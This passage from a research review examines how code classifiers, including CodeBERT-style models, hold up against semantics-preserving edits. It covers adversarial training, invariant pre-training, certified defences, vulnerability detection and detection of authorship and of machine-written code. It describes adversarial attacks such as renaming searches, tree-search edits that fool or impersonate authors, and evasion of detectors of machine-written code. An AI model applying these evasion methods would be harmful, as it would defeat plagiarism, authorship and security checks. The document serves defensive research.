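A classifier that relies on the name `total` may have a low first term but a high second term. To lower both, it must rely on features that the two versions share, such as the loop.

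The copies can come from random edits or from an attack. Zhang and colleagues used MHM, their renaming search, to make 2,000 adversarial examples from POJ-104 training programs. They added these examples to the original 38,924 programs, retrained both classifiers from scratch, and attacked them again. The last column of the table is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | MHM's success rate (%) | Estimated worst-case accuracy (%) |
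|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9 | 71.3 | 26.7 |
| LSTM, retrained | 94.0 | 46.4 | 50.4 |
| ASTNN | 98.2 | 92.1 | 7.8 |
| ASTNN, retrained | 98.1 | 54.7 | 44.4 |

Adding adversarial examples that enlarged the training set by about 5% made the classifiers much more robust, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the new programs breaking the link between names and labels. A name such as `sushu` ("prime number") is a less reliable clue once the training set includes prime-number programs with unrelated names. MHM still succeeded on about half of the programs after this training. Adding more adversarial examples made the classifiers more robust but eventually tended to lower their clean accuracy.

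### Training against the worst edit

A random copy is often too easy, and an adversarial example made before training may no longer mislead the classifier once its weights change. Adversarial training in the stricter sense therefore looks for a damaging version of each program during training. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, define the objective as

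```
choose the weights w that minimise
    the average over training programs (x, y) of
        max over q in Q_k of  L(w, q(x), y)
```

Here Q_k contains every sequence of k edits, including every choice of new name, and q(x) is the program after the edits in q. The attacker chooses edits to reach the inner maximum, and the trainer adjusts the model to reach the outer minimum. Suppose three edited versions of Program A have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.4. Training on random copies lowers the average loss, 0.9, while adversarial training uses only the version with the highest loss, 2.4. If that loss falls to 0.3 and another version's rises to 0.5, the next training step uses the version with a loss of 0.5.

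Finding the exact maximum is impractical. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Their approximation chooses the edit separately from the new name or string. Before training, they apply each edit to each program and leave a hole where the new name or string will go. Here is the result for renaming `total` in Program A.

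```c
int n, ___ = 0;
scanf("%d", &n);
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
    ___ = ___ + i;
}
printf("%d\n", ___);
```

During training, they fill the hole using gradients, much as DAMP chooses a name, and keep the filled-in version with the highest loss. This avoids running an editing tool at every training step. They also train only with k = 1, which requires eight sketches per program, one for each kind of edit, compared with 8^5 = 32,768 sequences for k = 5.

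They tested the method on predicting method names in Java and Python, not on problem classification. The two models were seq2seq, which reads tokens in order, and code2seq, which reads paths through the syntax tree. The table gives F1 scores on one of the two Java datasets, before and after an attack that makes one edit per program.

| Training | seq2seq, clean | seq2seq, attacked | code2seq, clean | code2seq, attacked |
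|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited programs | 32.3 | 17.2 | 39.2 | 19.6 |
| Random edited copies added | 32.6 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 19.7 |
| Worst edit, random names | 38.1 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
| Worst edit, worst names | 37.8 | 32.8 | 40.6 | 27.5 |

Training on randomly edited copies of programs helped seq2seq a little and code2seq hardly at all. Full adversarial training raised F1 under attack by about 14 points for seq2seq and 6 for code2seq across four datasets. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq benefits less because a single edit can alter many of the paths it takes as input. Part of seq2seq's gain reflects better naming in general, since its F1 on unedited programs rose too, but its drop under attack also shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

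Adversarial training also helped against longer sequences of edits. When the attacker could make five edits, the normally trained seq2seq model fell from 32.3 to 9.8 on the same dataset, while the adversarially trained one fell only from 37.8 to 29.7. However, the five edits came from the same eight kinds, and one of these, inserting a print statement, would be unsuitable for problem classification.

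### Pulling a program and its edited version together

Researchers have to repeat adversarial training for every task, but building robustness into pre-training might benefit every later task. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, from August 2026, tests a method for doing this, InvPT, on four existing transformers with about 125 million weights each: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, ContraBERT_C and ContraBERT_G. The two ContraBERT models had already been through an earlier form of contrastive training, which used written descriptions as well as code.

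InvPT continues a model's pre-training on Java and Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code. It applies one of six edits at a time:

- giving all variables random names
- turning `while` loops into `for` loops
- turning `for` loops into `while` loops
- replacing `x++` with `x += 1`
- replacing `x += 1` with `x = x + 1`
- negating an `if` condition and swapping the branches

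Each test program undergoes every edit that applies to it, one after another. For Program A, these edits could be the renaming and loop conversion shown earlier, plus two rewrites of the loop's update, from `i++` to `i += 1` and then to `i = i + 1`.

Only the renaming, the second increment rule and the branch swap apply to Python, so the Python test is milder than the others.

The training objective has two parts. One is masked language modelling, averaged over the original and edited code. The other is a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for giving a program and its edited versions similar vectors. For program i, it is

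```
− average over positives p of  ln( exp(s(i,p)/0.1) / sum over all j ≠ i of exp(s(i,j)/0.1) )
```

The positives are the other versions of the same function in the current batch, and s is the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. If a program has a similarity of 0.8 to its edited version and 0.6 and 0.1 to two unrelated programs, the loss is 0.13. Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.6 would raise the loss to 2.13. Without the unrelated programs, the model could reach a perfect score by giving every program the same vector.

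Older contrastive methods allow only one positive per program, so they push two edited versions of a function apart if both appear in a batch. InvPT avoids this by giving all versions of a function the same ID. It also adds easy positives, which are unedited copies with different tokens masked. But it links a program only to versions of itself. If Programs A and B, which solve the same exercise, were in the same batch, the loss would push them apart, and fine-tuning on the exercise labels would have to bring them back together.

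The table shows accuracy on problem classification before and after the edits, in percent and rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ-104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 97.8 → 65.8 | 98.9 → 63.3 | 89.6 → 39.9 | 98.5 → 51.0 |
| with InvPT | 98.2 → 70.1 | 99.0 → 82.4 | 89.9 → 43.7 | 98.6 → 53.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.0 → 67.5 | 99.1 → 78.5 | 89.7 → 41.5 | 98.7 → 52.0 |
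| with InvPT | 98.1 → 71.3 | 99.1 → 84.6 | 90.0 → 44.2 | 98.5 → 52.7 |
| ContraBERT_C | 97.9 → 67.3 | 98.9 → 72.6 | 89.5 → 41.5 | 98.5 → 51.2 |
| with InvPT | 98.1 → 71.4 | 99.0 → 83.3 | 89.9 → 42.5 | 98.7 → 53.2 |
| ContraBERT_G | 98.2 → 68.6 | 99.1 → 78.6 | 89.5 → 41.2 | 98.6 → 50.4 |
| with InvPT | 98.2 → 71.5 | 99.1 → 83.4 | 89.7 → 42.9 | 98.7 → 53.7 |

InvPT improved accuracy on edited programs in all 16 comparisons, by a median of 3.56 points, and barely affected accuracy on unedited ones. But the edits had lowered the original models' accuracy by 20 to 50 points, and InvPT typically recovered only 8.7% of that loss. Even with InvPT, the models misclassified almost half of the edited programs in POJ-104. The largest gain, 19.16 points for CodeBERT on Python800, is an outlier, and each result comes from a single run.

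Some of the loss may come from truncation, which invariance training can't fix. The models read only the first 400 tokens, and a transformer's tokenizer splits a random name into several tokens where a common word might take one, so renaming could push more of a long program past the cut-off. The study doesn't test this, and it reports the edits only in combination, so the share of the loss due to renaming is unknown.

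The gains were larger in retrieval. The next table gives MAP@R, in percent, on edited programs.

| Model | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ-104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 51.16 | 62.17 | 25.59 | 55.96 |
| CodeBERT with InvPT, no contrastive loss | 56.12 | 68.27 | 28.47 | 57.51 |
| CodeBERT with InvPT | 59.27 | 70.55 | 31.43 | 62.03 |
| ContraBERT_C | 49.64 | 63.41 | 27.09 | 62.76 |
| ContraBERT_G | 53.79 | 65.98 | 29.11 | 64.20 |

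On Java250, InvPT raised CodeBERT's score on edited programs by 8.11 points. Its score on unedited programs also rose, from 77.28 to 82.44, so most of the gain reflects better retrieval in general. The edits lowered CodeBERT's score by 26.1 points without InvPT and by 23.2 with it.

InvPT also improved results on C++1400 by 5.84 points in retrieval and 3.77 in classification, although its extra pre-training included no C or C++. The researchers attribute this to constructs that the languages share, such as loops, branches and increments, and to their similar keywords and symbols. POJ-104 was the exception in retrieval, where both ContraBERT models outperformed CodeBERT with InvPT. Applying InvPT to ContraBERT_C added only 0.77 points there, perhaps because its earlier contrastive training had already provided most of the benefit.

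*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* concludes that the contrastive loss is the main source of the improvement, but the retrieval scores only partly support this. Without that loss, continued pre-training on original and edited code produced 5.0 of the 8.1 points gained on Java250 and 6.1 of the 8.4 on Python800. The contrastive loss accounts for most of the gain only on POJ-104 and, narrowly, on C++1400.

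More importantly, the study doesn't compare InvPT, which takes about 80 GPU-hours per model, with simply adding the same edited copies during fine-tuning. It also doesn't test replacing all variable names with standard ones, which would cancel the renaming without any extra pre-training. Fine-tuning on unedited programs might also undo some of InvPT's gains. *CLAWSAT* (2022) criticises ContraCode, an earlier contrastive method for code, for neglecting how pre-training and fine-tuning interact.

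### A guarantee for renamed identifiers

A better score under one attack doesn't guarantee robustness to the next. Han, Song and colleagues (2026) aim for such a guarantee in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*. Their method, EnBecome, requires no training. It makes 100 copies of an incoming program. In each copy, it randomly picks 90% of the identifiers and inserts, replaces or deletes some of their characters. The model labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction. An adversarial name usually works only in its exact form, so changing its characters tends to make it ineffective.

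The guarantee takes the form of a certified radius r, the number of identifiers an attacker can rename without changing the winning label. The proof assumes that the method masks the selected identifiers, replacing them all with the same blank. Suppose a program has ten identifiers, and each copy keeps one and masks nine. If an attacker renames r identifiers and the copy keeps one of the others, masking hides every change. The original and attacked programs then produce identical copies, which get the same label. The attack can therefore affect only the copies that keep a renamed identifier. Their expected share is β = r/10 here, and in general

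```
β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)
```

where h is the number of identifiers, k is the number kept, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The radius is the largest r for which

```
lower − β × upper > 0.5
```

Lower and upper are statistical bounds on the share of all possible copies that the model labels correctly. If the model labels all 100 sampled copies correctly, the bounds are about 0.933 and 1. For r = 4, the result is 0.933 − 0.4 = 0.533, which is enough. For r = 5, it is 0.433, which is too low. The radius is therefore 4, so even a unanimous vote protects against renaming at most four of the ten identifiers.

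Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 for vulnerability detection, where programs had an average of 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they had 8.20, though an individual program can have a radius of zero. The guarantee covers only renaming, not loop changes or dead code. It relies on sampling, so it holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

A more serious problem is that EnBecome doesn't mask identifiers. If an attacker renames `total` to `maxindex`, EnBecome might turn the original into `totQal` and the attacked version into `maxinQex`. The copies still differ, so the central step of the proof fails, and the published radii are not guarantees for the method that Han and colleagues tested. Replacing identifiers with a fixed blank would repair this step. The proof also assumes that whether a copy is labelled correctly doesn't depend on which identifiers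 it keeps, which would be false for a program whose label depends on one name. Subtracting β without multiplying it by the upper bound would avoid this assumption and make the radius slightly more conservative.

CodeBERT's clean accuracy changed little with EnBecome. In vulnerability detection it rose from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the paper's abstract describes this 0.29-point change as a drop. Other models lost up to 2.4 points, and accuracy on a dataset of faulty contest programs fell by 4.26%. The main drawback of EnBecome is that it is slow, because the model has to label 100 copies of each program. Vulnerability detection took 0.72 seconds per program, about 50 to 70 times as long as with RoPGen and SPACE, two defences that retrain the model.

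The method looks promising as a practical defence. On POJ-104, it reduced the attack success rate from 32.10% to 1.93%, with an accuracy of 96.72%. However, the attacks appear to have searched for errors in the undefended model, so an attacker who searched for errors in the vote itself might do better.

### Declining to answer

A problem classifier normally picks one of its labels even for a program that solves none of the exercises. Rejecting programs whose highest softmax probability is low may miss such a program, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of (8, 1, 0) and (1, −6, −7) both give the first class a probability of 99.9%, although each score in the second set is 7 lower.

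Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, instead uses a quantity called energy:

```
energy = −ln( e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + ... + e^(score K) )
```

The two examples have energies of about −8 and −1. The system rejects programs whose energy is above a threshold. To widen the gap, training adds a penalty when a familiar program's energy is too high or an unfamiliar program's is too low. The familiar programs came from POJ-104, and the unfamiliar ones were 60,000 C programs from CodeNet, which needed no labels.

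For a tree-based network, a softmax probability threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar programs also rejected 99.7% of the familiar ones. Using energy instead reduced this to 68.6%, and using energy with the added penalty reduced it to 0.0%. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 95.4% compared with 95.1%.

The near-perfect result is probably too optimistic, because the unfamiliar programs came from CodeNet in both the training and test sets. The network may have learned to tell the two collections apart by their contributors' habits, such as typical variable names. A stricter test would use unfamiliar programs from a third source, or leave some POJ-104 exercises out of training and check whether the classifier rejects their solutions.

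Bielik and Vechev let their models abstain when uncertain and use adversarial training to make the remaining predictions more robust. Abstaining prevents wrong labels, but someone else must then classify the program. If a plagiarism detector abstains on a disguised copy and nobody reviews it, the plagiarism goes undetected.

### Learning the edits instead of the invariance

A classifier can do well on the kinds of edits it saw in training without having learned that names and loop forms are irrelevant to the label. InvPT, for example, always renames variables to random strings. A model could learn to ignore names that look random and still rely on ordinary words. It would then do well in InvPT's test and badly against MHM or CODA, which use names from real programs. InvPT's branch swapping can also be recognizable, because swapping an `if` that has no `else` produces an empty first branch,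 which programmers rarely write.

The table compares the edits that each study used in training and testing.

| Study | Edits in training | Edits in the test | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MHM's renamings | MHM's renamings | Problem classification |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Eight edits, one at a time | The same eight, up to five in a row | Method naming |
| *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* | Six edits, one at a time | The same six, combined | Problem classification, retrieval |
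| Han and colleagues, testing RoPGen | Changes of coding style | MHM, ALERT and CODA | Vulnerability and clone detection |
| Han and colleagues, testing SPACE | Changes to the model's internal vectors | MHM, ALERT and CODA | Vulnerability and clone detection |
| Bui | None | Five edits | Method naming |

The first three studies test new programs or new combinations, but no new kinds of edit. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* acknowledges this and claims invariance only to its own family of edits.

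Some evidence suggests that robustness can extend to edits not used in training. In Han and colleagues' vulnerability detection test, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 42.4% to 21.8% with RoPGen and 27.3% with SPACE, though neither defence trained on those attacks. RoPGen's style changes may still overlap with the attacks' renamings. Bui's energy penalty avoids this problem because it uses no edited programs. It lowered the prediction change rate for all five models under all five edits, by 5.9 percentage points on average. For the tree-based network, the rate under renaming fell from 22.5% to 15.5%. But these models also trained on hundreds of thousands of additional programs, which may account for some of the improvement.

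None of this evidence comes from problem classification. A fair test on that task would group the edits into families, such as names, loops, branches, dead code and statement order. Researchers would train a classifier on all families but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each family. For comparison, they would also train one classifier without edits and another on the held-out family. Suppose that, on programs with edited loops, the classifier trained without edits scores 60%, the one trained on the other families scores 67%, and the one trained on loop edits scores 88%. Training on the other families has then closed a quarter of the gap (7 of 28 points). A share close to zero would mean that the classifier had learned only the particular edits it was trained on.

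The test should also use a different editing tool and different replacement names from those in training, because each tool leaves its own traces. Attacks should search for new adversarial examples against the retrained classifier, since those found for the old weights may fail on the new ones by accident. The test should include some edits that change the correct label, so that a classifier can't score well by ignoring differences that matter.

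## Do the findings hold when the label is not the problem solved?

A program keeps its problem label as long as it still solves the exercise. Other labels depend on other properties of the code, so different edits preserve them. Here are two versions of a C function that stores a value in an array of 100 scores.

```c
// Unchecked
void put(int *scores, int i, int v) {
    scores[i] = v;
}

// Checked
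void put(int *scores, int i, int v) {
    if (i >= 0 && i < 100) scores[i] = v;
}
```

If an exercise guarantees that `i` is between 0 and 99, the versions with and without the bounds check do the same thing, and adding the check leaves the problem label unchanged. If `i` is 500, the unchecked version writes outside the array, which an attacker may be able to exploit, while the checked version does nothing. Adding the check can therefore change the label from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable". Edits used to test a vulnerability detector have to preserve behaviour even on inputs that an exercise would rule out.

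| Label | What decides it | After renaming all variables | After adding the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | Behaviour on permitted inputs | Same | Same |
| Vulnerable | Behaviour on every input that can reach the code | Same | May change |
| Author | Who wrote the program | Same if the author makes the edit, but with less evidence | Same if the author makes the edit |
| Machine-written | How the program came about | Unclear if a person makes the edit | Unclear if a person makes the edit |

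### Devign and PrimeVul

Devign is a widely used dataset for vulnerability detection. It was built from commits (recorded changes to the code) in two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, selected by searching the commit descriptions for security-related keywords. Four security researchers spent 600 working hours deciding which commits fixed a vulnerability. The old versions of the functions those commits changed were labelled "vulnerable", and functions from the other commits were labelled "not vulnerable". The version of Devign in CodeXGLUE has about 26,400 C functions, nearly half of them labelled vulnerable.

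PrimeVul is larger, with about 236,000 C and C++ functions and more than 140 types of weakness, according to *SoK*, a survey of security research on code models (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The survey describes PrimeVul's labels as accurate. Neither dataset includes executable tests, so researchers can't simply run an edited function to confirm that its flaw is still there.

### Training on one edit and testing on another

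The previous section proposed training a classifier on some kinds of edit and testing it on others. Risse and Böhme ran a similar test on vulnerability detectors in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They used six transformers, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and 11 edits, such as renaming a function's parameters, reordering them, and inserting comments or code that never runs. Besides Devign, they used VulDeePecker, a dataset of code samples with mainly buffer and resource-management errors.

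The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, from editing the test programs. Each change is relative to a model trained and tested on unedited code.

| Training programs | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Edited in the same way as the test programs | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Edited in a different way | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same edit recovered most of the lost performance, but training on a different edit lowered performance further. The models had apparently learned to handle one particular edit rather than irrelevant changes in general.

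The models averaged 65.7% accuracy on unedited Devign functions, only about 12 points above the roughly 54% they would score by always answering "not vulnerable". A loss of 2.5 points is therefore about a fifth of that advantage.

Risse and Böhme also trained models on a random mixture of edits that excluded only the one used in testing. This recovered part of the lost performance. However, the mixture often included edits similar to the missing one, such as another way of inserting a comment, so the result doesn't show that training on varied edits protects against an entirely new kind of edit.

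The most damaging edits also differed from those in problem classification. Renaming parameters or the function itself lowered scores by about one percentage point or less. Pasting code from the training set into a comment lowered them by between 2.1 and 11.5 points, depending on the model, although a comment cannot create or remove a vulnerability. Reordering the parameters lowered them by between 2.3 and 10.6 points. That edit is safe only if every call to the function changes to match, and the dataset doesn't include the calls.

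### Flawed functions and their repaired versions

A vulnerability detector should keep its answer when an edit leaves the flaw in place, and change it when an edit repairs the flaw. To test whether detectors meet the second requirement, Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, which contains about 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign and the repaired version of each.

The six models, trained on Devign as usual, had an average accuracy of 43.4% on these pairs. A model that gave both versions of every function the same label would score 50%, so an average below 50% means that the models reversed the two labels more often than they got both right. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have reversed the labels of at least 41% of the pairs.

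Training on pairs raised the average accuracy on new pairs to 59.8%, but these models scored only 55.9% on the ordinary Devign test set, barely above the accuracy of the trivial answer.

Tests that use only label-preserving edits could not have exposed this failure.

### When a function alone does not settle its label

The unchecked `put` function is vulnerable only if some other part of the program can call it with a bad index, which can't happen if every caller checks `i` first. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, argue that a function by itself usually doesn't contain enough information to determine its label.

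They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of the datasets Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul. Two security researchers examined each function together with the commit that had changed it. Only 151 of the 300 were the source of a vulnerability, including 47 of the 100 from Devign. In an earlier check of Devign, Risse and Böhme had confirmed 68 out of 100, so experts' judgements vary too. Commits had changed many of the mislabelled functions for another reason, such as to pass an extra argument to the flawed function.

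All 151 confirmed vulnerabilities depended on something outside the function, most often another function or the values of its arguments. Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82.

Models can still score well because the datasets contain other clues. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without the order or structure of the code.

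| Dataset and measure | Best published model (%) | Word counts only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Devign, accuracy | 67.6 | 63.2 |
| BigVul, F1 | 96.5 | 86.0 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 48.3 | 11.1 |

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) had earlier found evidence of such clues in the VulDeePecker data. Certain buffer sizes occurred in only one of the two classes, and a linear classifier using short word sequences did better than the original neural network.

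Risse and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot soundly evaluate vulnerability detection as a yes-or-no question about single functions. This goes a little too far, because a model could beat chance for a legitimate reason. A function that uses an index without checking it is probably more likely to be flawed than one with a check, even if confirming the flaw requires looking at the callers. The word-count results show that a model can score highly without understanding the code but, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't show that the leading models do this.

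More accurate labels, like those claimed for PrimeVul, would fix the labelling errors but not the missing context. If an edited function behaves exactly as before on every input, and its callers stay the same, its true label cannot have changed, whatever that label is, so the prediction change rate is still meaningful on these datasets. Accuracy under edits is less meaningful because it is measured against labels that contain errors.

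### Authorship: when the edit removes the evidence

Google Code Jam, the source of the GCJ-297 problem-classification set, is also the classic data source for identifying a program's author. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, chose it because all contestants solve the same problems, so their programs differ mostly in style. In an ordinary project, one person might write the user interface and another the network code, and a classifier could tell them apart by what their code does.

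The same archive can therefore be used for both problem classification, where a model should ignore a contestant's preference for `while` loops, and authorship classification, where it should use that preference.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a random forest to identify a program's author from layout, words and syntax-tree features. It was right 95% of the time with 250 contestants who had each written nine programs, all for the same nine problems. Accuracy rose to 98% when the contestants had solved different problems, probably because the problem then helped identify the author. With 1,600 contestants, accuracy was still about 93%.

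Some evidence of authorship is easy to remove. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, trained a classifier on layout features alone, such as indentation and the placement of brackets. It correctly attributed 27.5% of programs by 204 authors, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had processed the code. The formatter had erased most of the differences the classifier could use, so the drop doesn't reveal a defect in the classifier. Formatting doesn't change who wrote a program, but no classifier restricted to layout could be expected to identify the author afterwards.

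Problem classification doesn't have this difficulty, because semantics-preserving edits leave the evidence for the label intact.

### The 2019 attack

Quiring and colleagues then attacked two stronger classifiers that don't rely on layout. On their data, a random forest based on the 2015 method was 90.4% accurate and a neural network was 88.4% accurate. The data was 1,632 C++ programs by 204 authors, who each solved the same eight problems. The researchers trained the classifiers on seven problems and tested them on the eighth.

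The attacker could submit programs and see the score for each author. The attack used Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible edit sequences, tries random continuations, and focuses on the branches that have worked best so far. The edits included converting loops, changing how a program declares its variables, and replacing C++ output commands with `printf`.

The attack misled both classifiers on 99% of the programs they had originally labelled correctly, which reduced their accuracy to about 1%. The attacker could also imitate a particular person, which a malware author could use to blame someone else. In tests with 20 programmers, an attacker with two sample programs by the target succeeded in 77% of imitation attempts against the random forest and 81% against the neural network. Without samples, the rates were 71% and 69%.

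Every edited program produced the same output as the original on the contest's test file. Fifteen students and professionals who tried to tell edited programs from originals were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unlike the formatter, these edits seem in most cases to have confused the classifiers without erasing the evidence of who wrote the code. The attack usually added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in programs that averaged 74 lines, so most of the author's code was still there. Style can even survive compilation, which removes the layout and most of the names. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, 2015) reports identifying who wrote compiled Code Jam programs with an accuracy of 96% for 100 candidates and 83% for 600. A more direct test would be to retrain the classifier on edited programs, as in Damásio and colleagues' Game 2, and check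 whether its accuracy recovers.

### Authorship since 2019

Newer models appear to be harder to mislead. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) fine-tuned seven code models on about 12,000 programs by 463 developers. Edits misled an older neural network 42.18% of the time, and misled every newer model less often except Code Llama, which the researchers could only partially fine-tune. For one dataset, they could check edited programs by submitting them to LeetCode, the exercise website the originals came from.

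The most effective edits included removing comments, deleting unused code, adding print statements and changing the control flow. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute this to the number of tokens these edits change. But comments also reveal a lot about a programmer's style, so deleting them may work because it removes that evidence.

The contrastive pre-training of the two ContraBERT models included renamed variables, reordered statements and inserted dead code. The models were much more robust to these edits than CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, the models they were built on. This is consistent with the vulnerability results, in which training helped against the edits it included.

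General language models can attribute code to its author without being trained on that author's work. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave models one sample per author and ran a tournament over several rounds, because 500 samples would not fit into one prompt. The best accuracy for 500 C++ authors was 65%, compared with 0.2% for guessing. The models also showed promising resistance to attacks such as the one from 2019, and more when the prompt accounted for possible disguise.

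Language models can also help programmers hide their authorship. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite programs to mislead a random forest, and report that it was hard to keep the programs working. This matters because an attack that breaks a program has limited value to a programmer who needs to use it.

### SemEval-2026 Task 13

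SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Nakov, 2025) announced a 2026 competition on detecting machine-written code. Subtask A is to determine whether a person or a language model wrote a program, and Subtask B is to identify which language model wrote it. The third subtask includes code written jointly by people and machines, and code altered to hide its origin.

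In Subtask A, the training and test data differ on purpose. The 500,000 training programs solve algorithmic problems in Python (91%), C++ or Java. The 500,000 test programs also include Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, as well as code from research and commercial software. The subtask applies no behaviour-preserving edits to the programs, so it tests robustness to unfamiliar code, not to edits.

The usual score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of existing code models. The classifier that used GraphCodeBERT's vectors scored 98.2% on the validation set, which resembles the training data, but 25.1% on 1,000 test programs. They suspect the classifier had learned clues specific to Python, such as indentation patterns.

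They did better with a decision tree that uses only two features: the share of lines that are comments, and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. They added two rules. One flags programs that contain a lot of ordinary prose, and the other flags programs with a stray line such as `python`, left over from a chatbot's formatting. This system scored 67.4% and placed in the top 15% of submissions.

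Fine-tuning larger or more carefully trained models worked even better. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, balanced the training data across languages and trained for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained UniXcoder to give the same answer with and without a program's names, and hid random tokens.

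| System | Validation F1 (%) | Test F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT vectors, Yotkova and colleagues | 98.2 | 25.1 (1,000 programs) |
| CodeBERT baseline, reported by Berdichevsky and colleagues | Not given | 30.5 |
| Comment features and rules, Yotkova and colleagues | Not given | 67.4 |
| Language model, Berdichevsky and colleagues | Not given | 78.9 |
| UniXcoder, Chauhan and Nur | 99.3 | 84.5 |

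Even the best of these systems made far more errors on the test set than its validation score would suggest. The errors can also be harmful. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT and got a precision of 22% on unseen languages and domains. Nearly four in five of the programs it labelled machine-written were written by people, so a university that relied on such a detector would mostly accuse innocent students.

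Robustness to new languages also doesn't imply robustness to edits. The decision tree transferred well because it uses only comments, which exist in every language, but a student can delete comments in seconds.

The classes in Subtask B are very uneven, since people wrote 88.4% of the programs. When Chauhan and Nur fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, it had an accuracy of 88.4% and a macro-F1 of 8.6%, almost exactly what a classifier would score by labeling every program "human".

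### Machine-written code that a person has edited

*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how small edits affect CodeGPTSensor, an existing detector of machine-written code. Renaming the variable `j` to `n` changed the detector's label for one Java method from machine-written, with 99.99% confidence, to human-written, with 99.95% confidence. Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop had the same effect on another method.

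Edited programs were added to the detector's training data to make the detector more robust. A genetic algorithm produced these programs by keeping a population of edited versions, changing them at random, and combining the new names from pairs of versions. It selects versions that mislead the detector, keep the meaning of the code, and differ little from the original. To decide which names to replace, it hides each one in turn and measures how much the detector's confidence in the correct label falls.

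The retrained detector, CodeGPTSensor+, was 99.2% accurate on unedited Python and 97.0% on unedited Java. On edited programs, its accuracy was 272.8% higher than the original detector's for Python and 190.8% higher for Java. These gains are relative, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the original detector must have been right on at most 27% of the edited Python programs and 34% of the Java ones. The comparison doesn't show how the new detector would handle other edits, such as a rewrite by a second language model.

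When a person edits a machine-written program enough, it becomes joint work, and neither "human" nor "machine" is the correct label. Changing one letter in a variable name clearly doesn't make the person the author of a method, but renaming everything, rewriting two loops and fixing a bug might make the program joint work. A program's behaviour doesn't show who wrote it, since a person and a machine can write identical programs. A benchmark therefore has to record how each program was written, and either limit how much people may edit it or include a separate class for joint work.

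Newer datasets take the second approach. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) contains over a million programs, including jointly written code and code designed to evade detection. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) found that detectors were far from ready for practical use, especially on unfamiliar, jointly written or disguised code.

### Which findings carry over

In every task, models relied on clues that happened to correlate with the label. These were a variable name meaning "prime number" in POJ-104, word counts and buffer sizes in the vulnerability datasets, and probably Python conventions in Task 13. Each clue worked well on test data from the same source as the training data but failed when the code changed.

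Here too, edits found by search do more damage than fixed edits. Fixed renamings barely affected the detectors trained on Devign, but STRIKE's search found edits that overturned almost all the correct answers of similarly inaccurate vulnerability detectors. Where researchers have compared different edits, training has helped mainly against the edits it included. The evidence for this is strongest in vulnerability detection and only suggestive in authorship.

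Missing context is specific to vulnerability detection, because the programs in POJ-104 and CodeNet are complete and their labels don't depend on unseen callers. Loss of evidence mainly affects authorship attribution and the detection of machine-written code, where an edit may remove the evidence needed to classify the program correctly. In problem classification, a drop from 90% to 50% would show that the classifier had missed evidence still present in the program. To interpret the same drop in authorship attribution, researchers would first have to establish how much evidence the edit had left.

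## How far can scores on these benchmarks be trusted?

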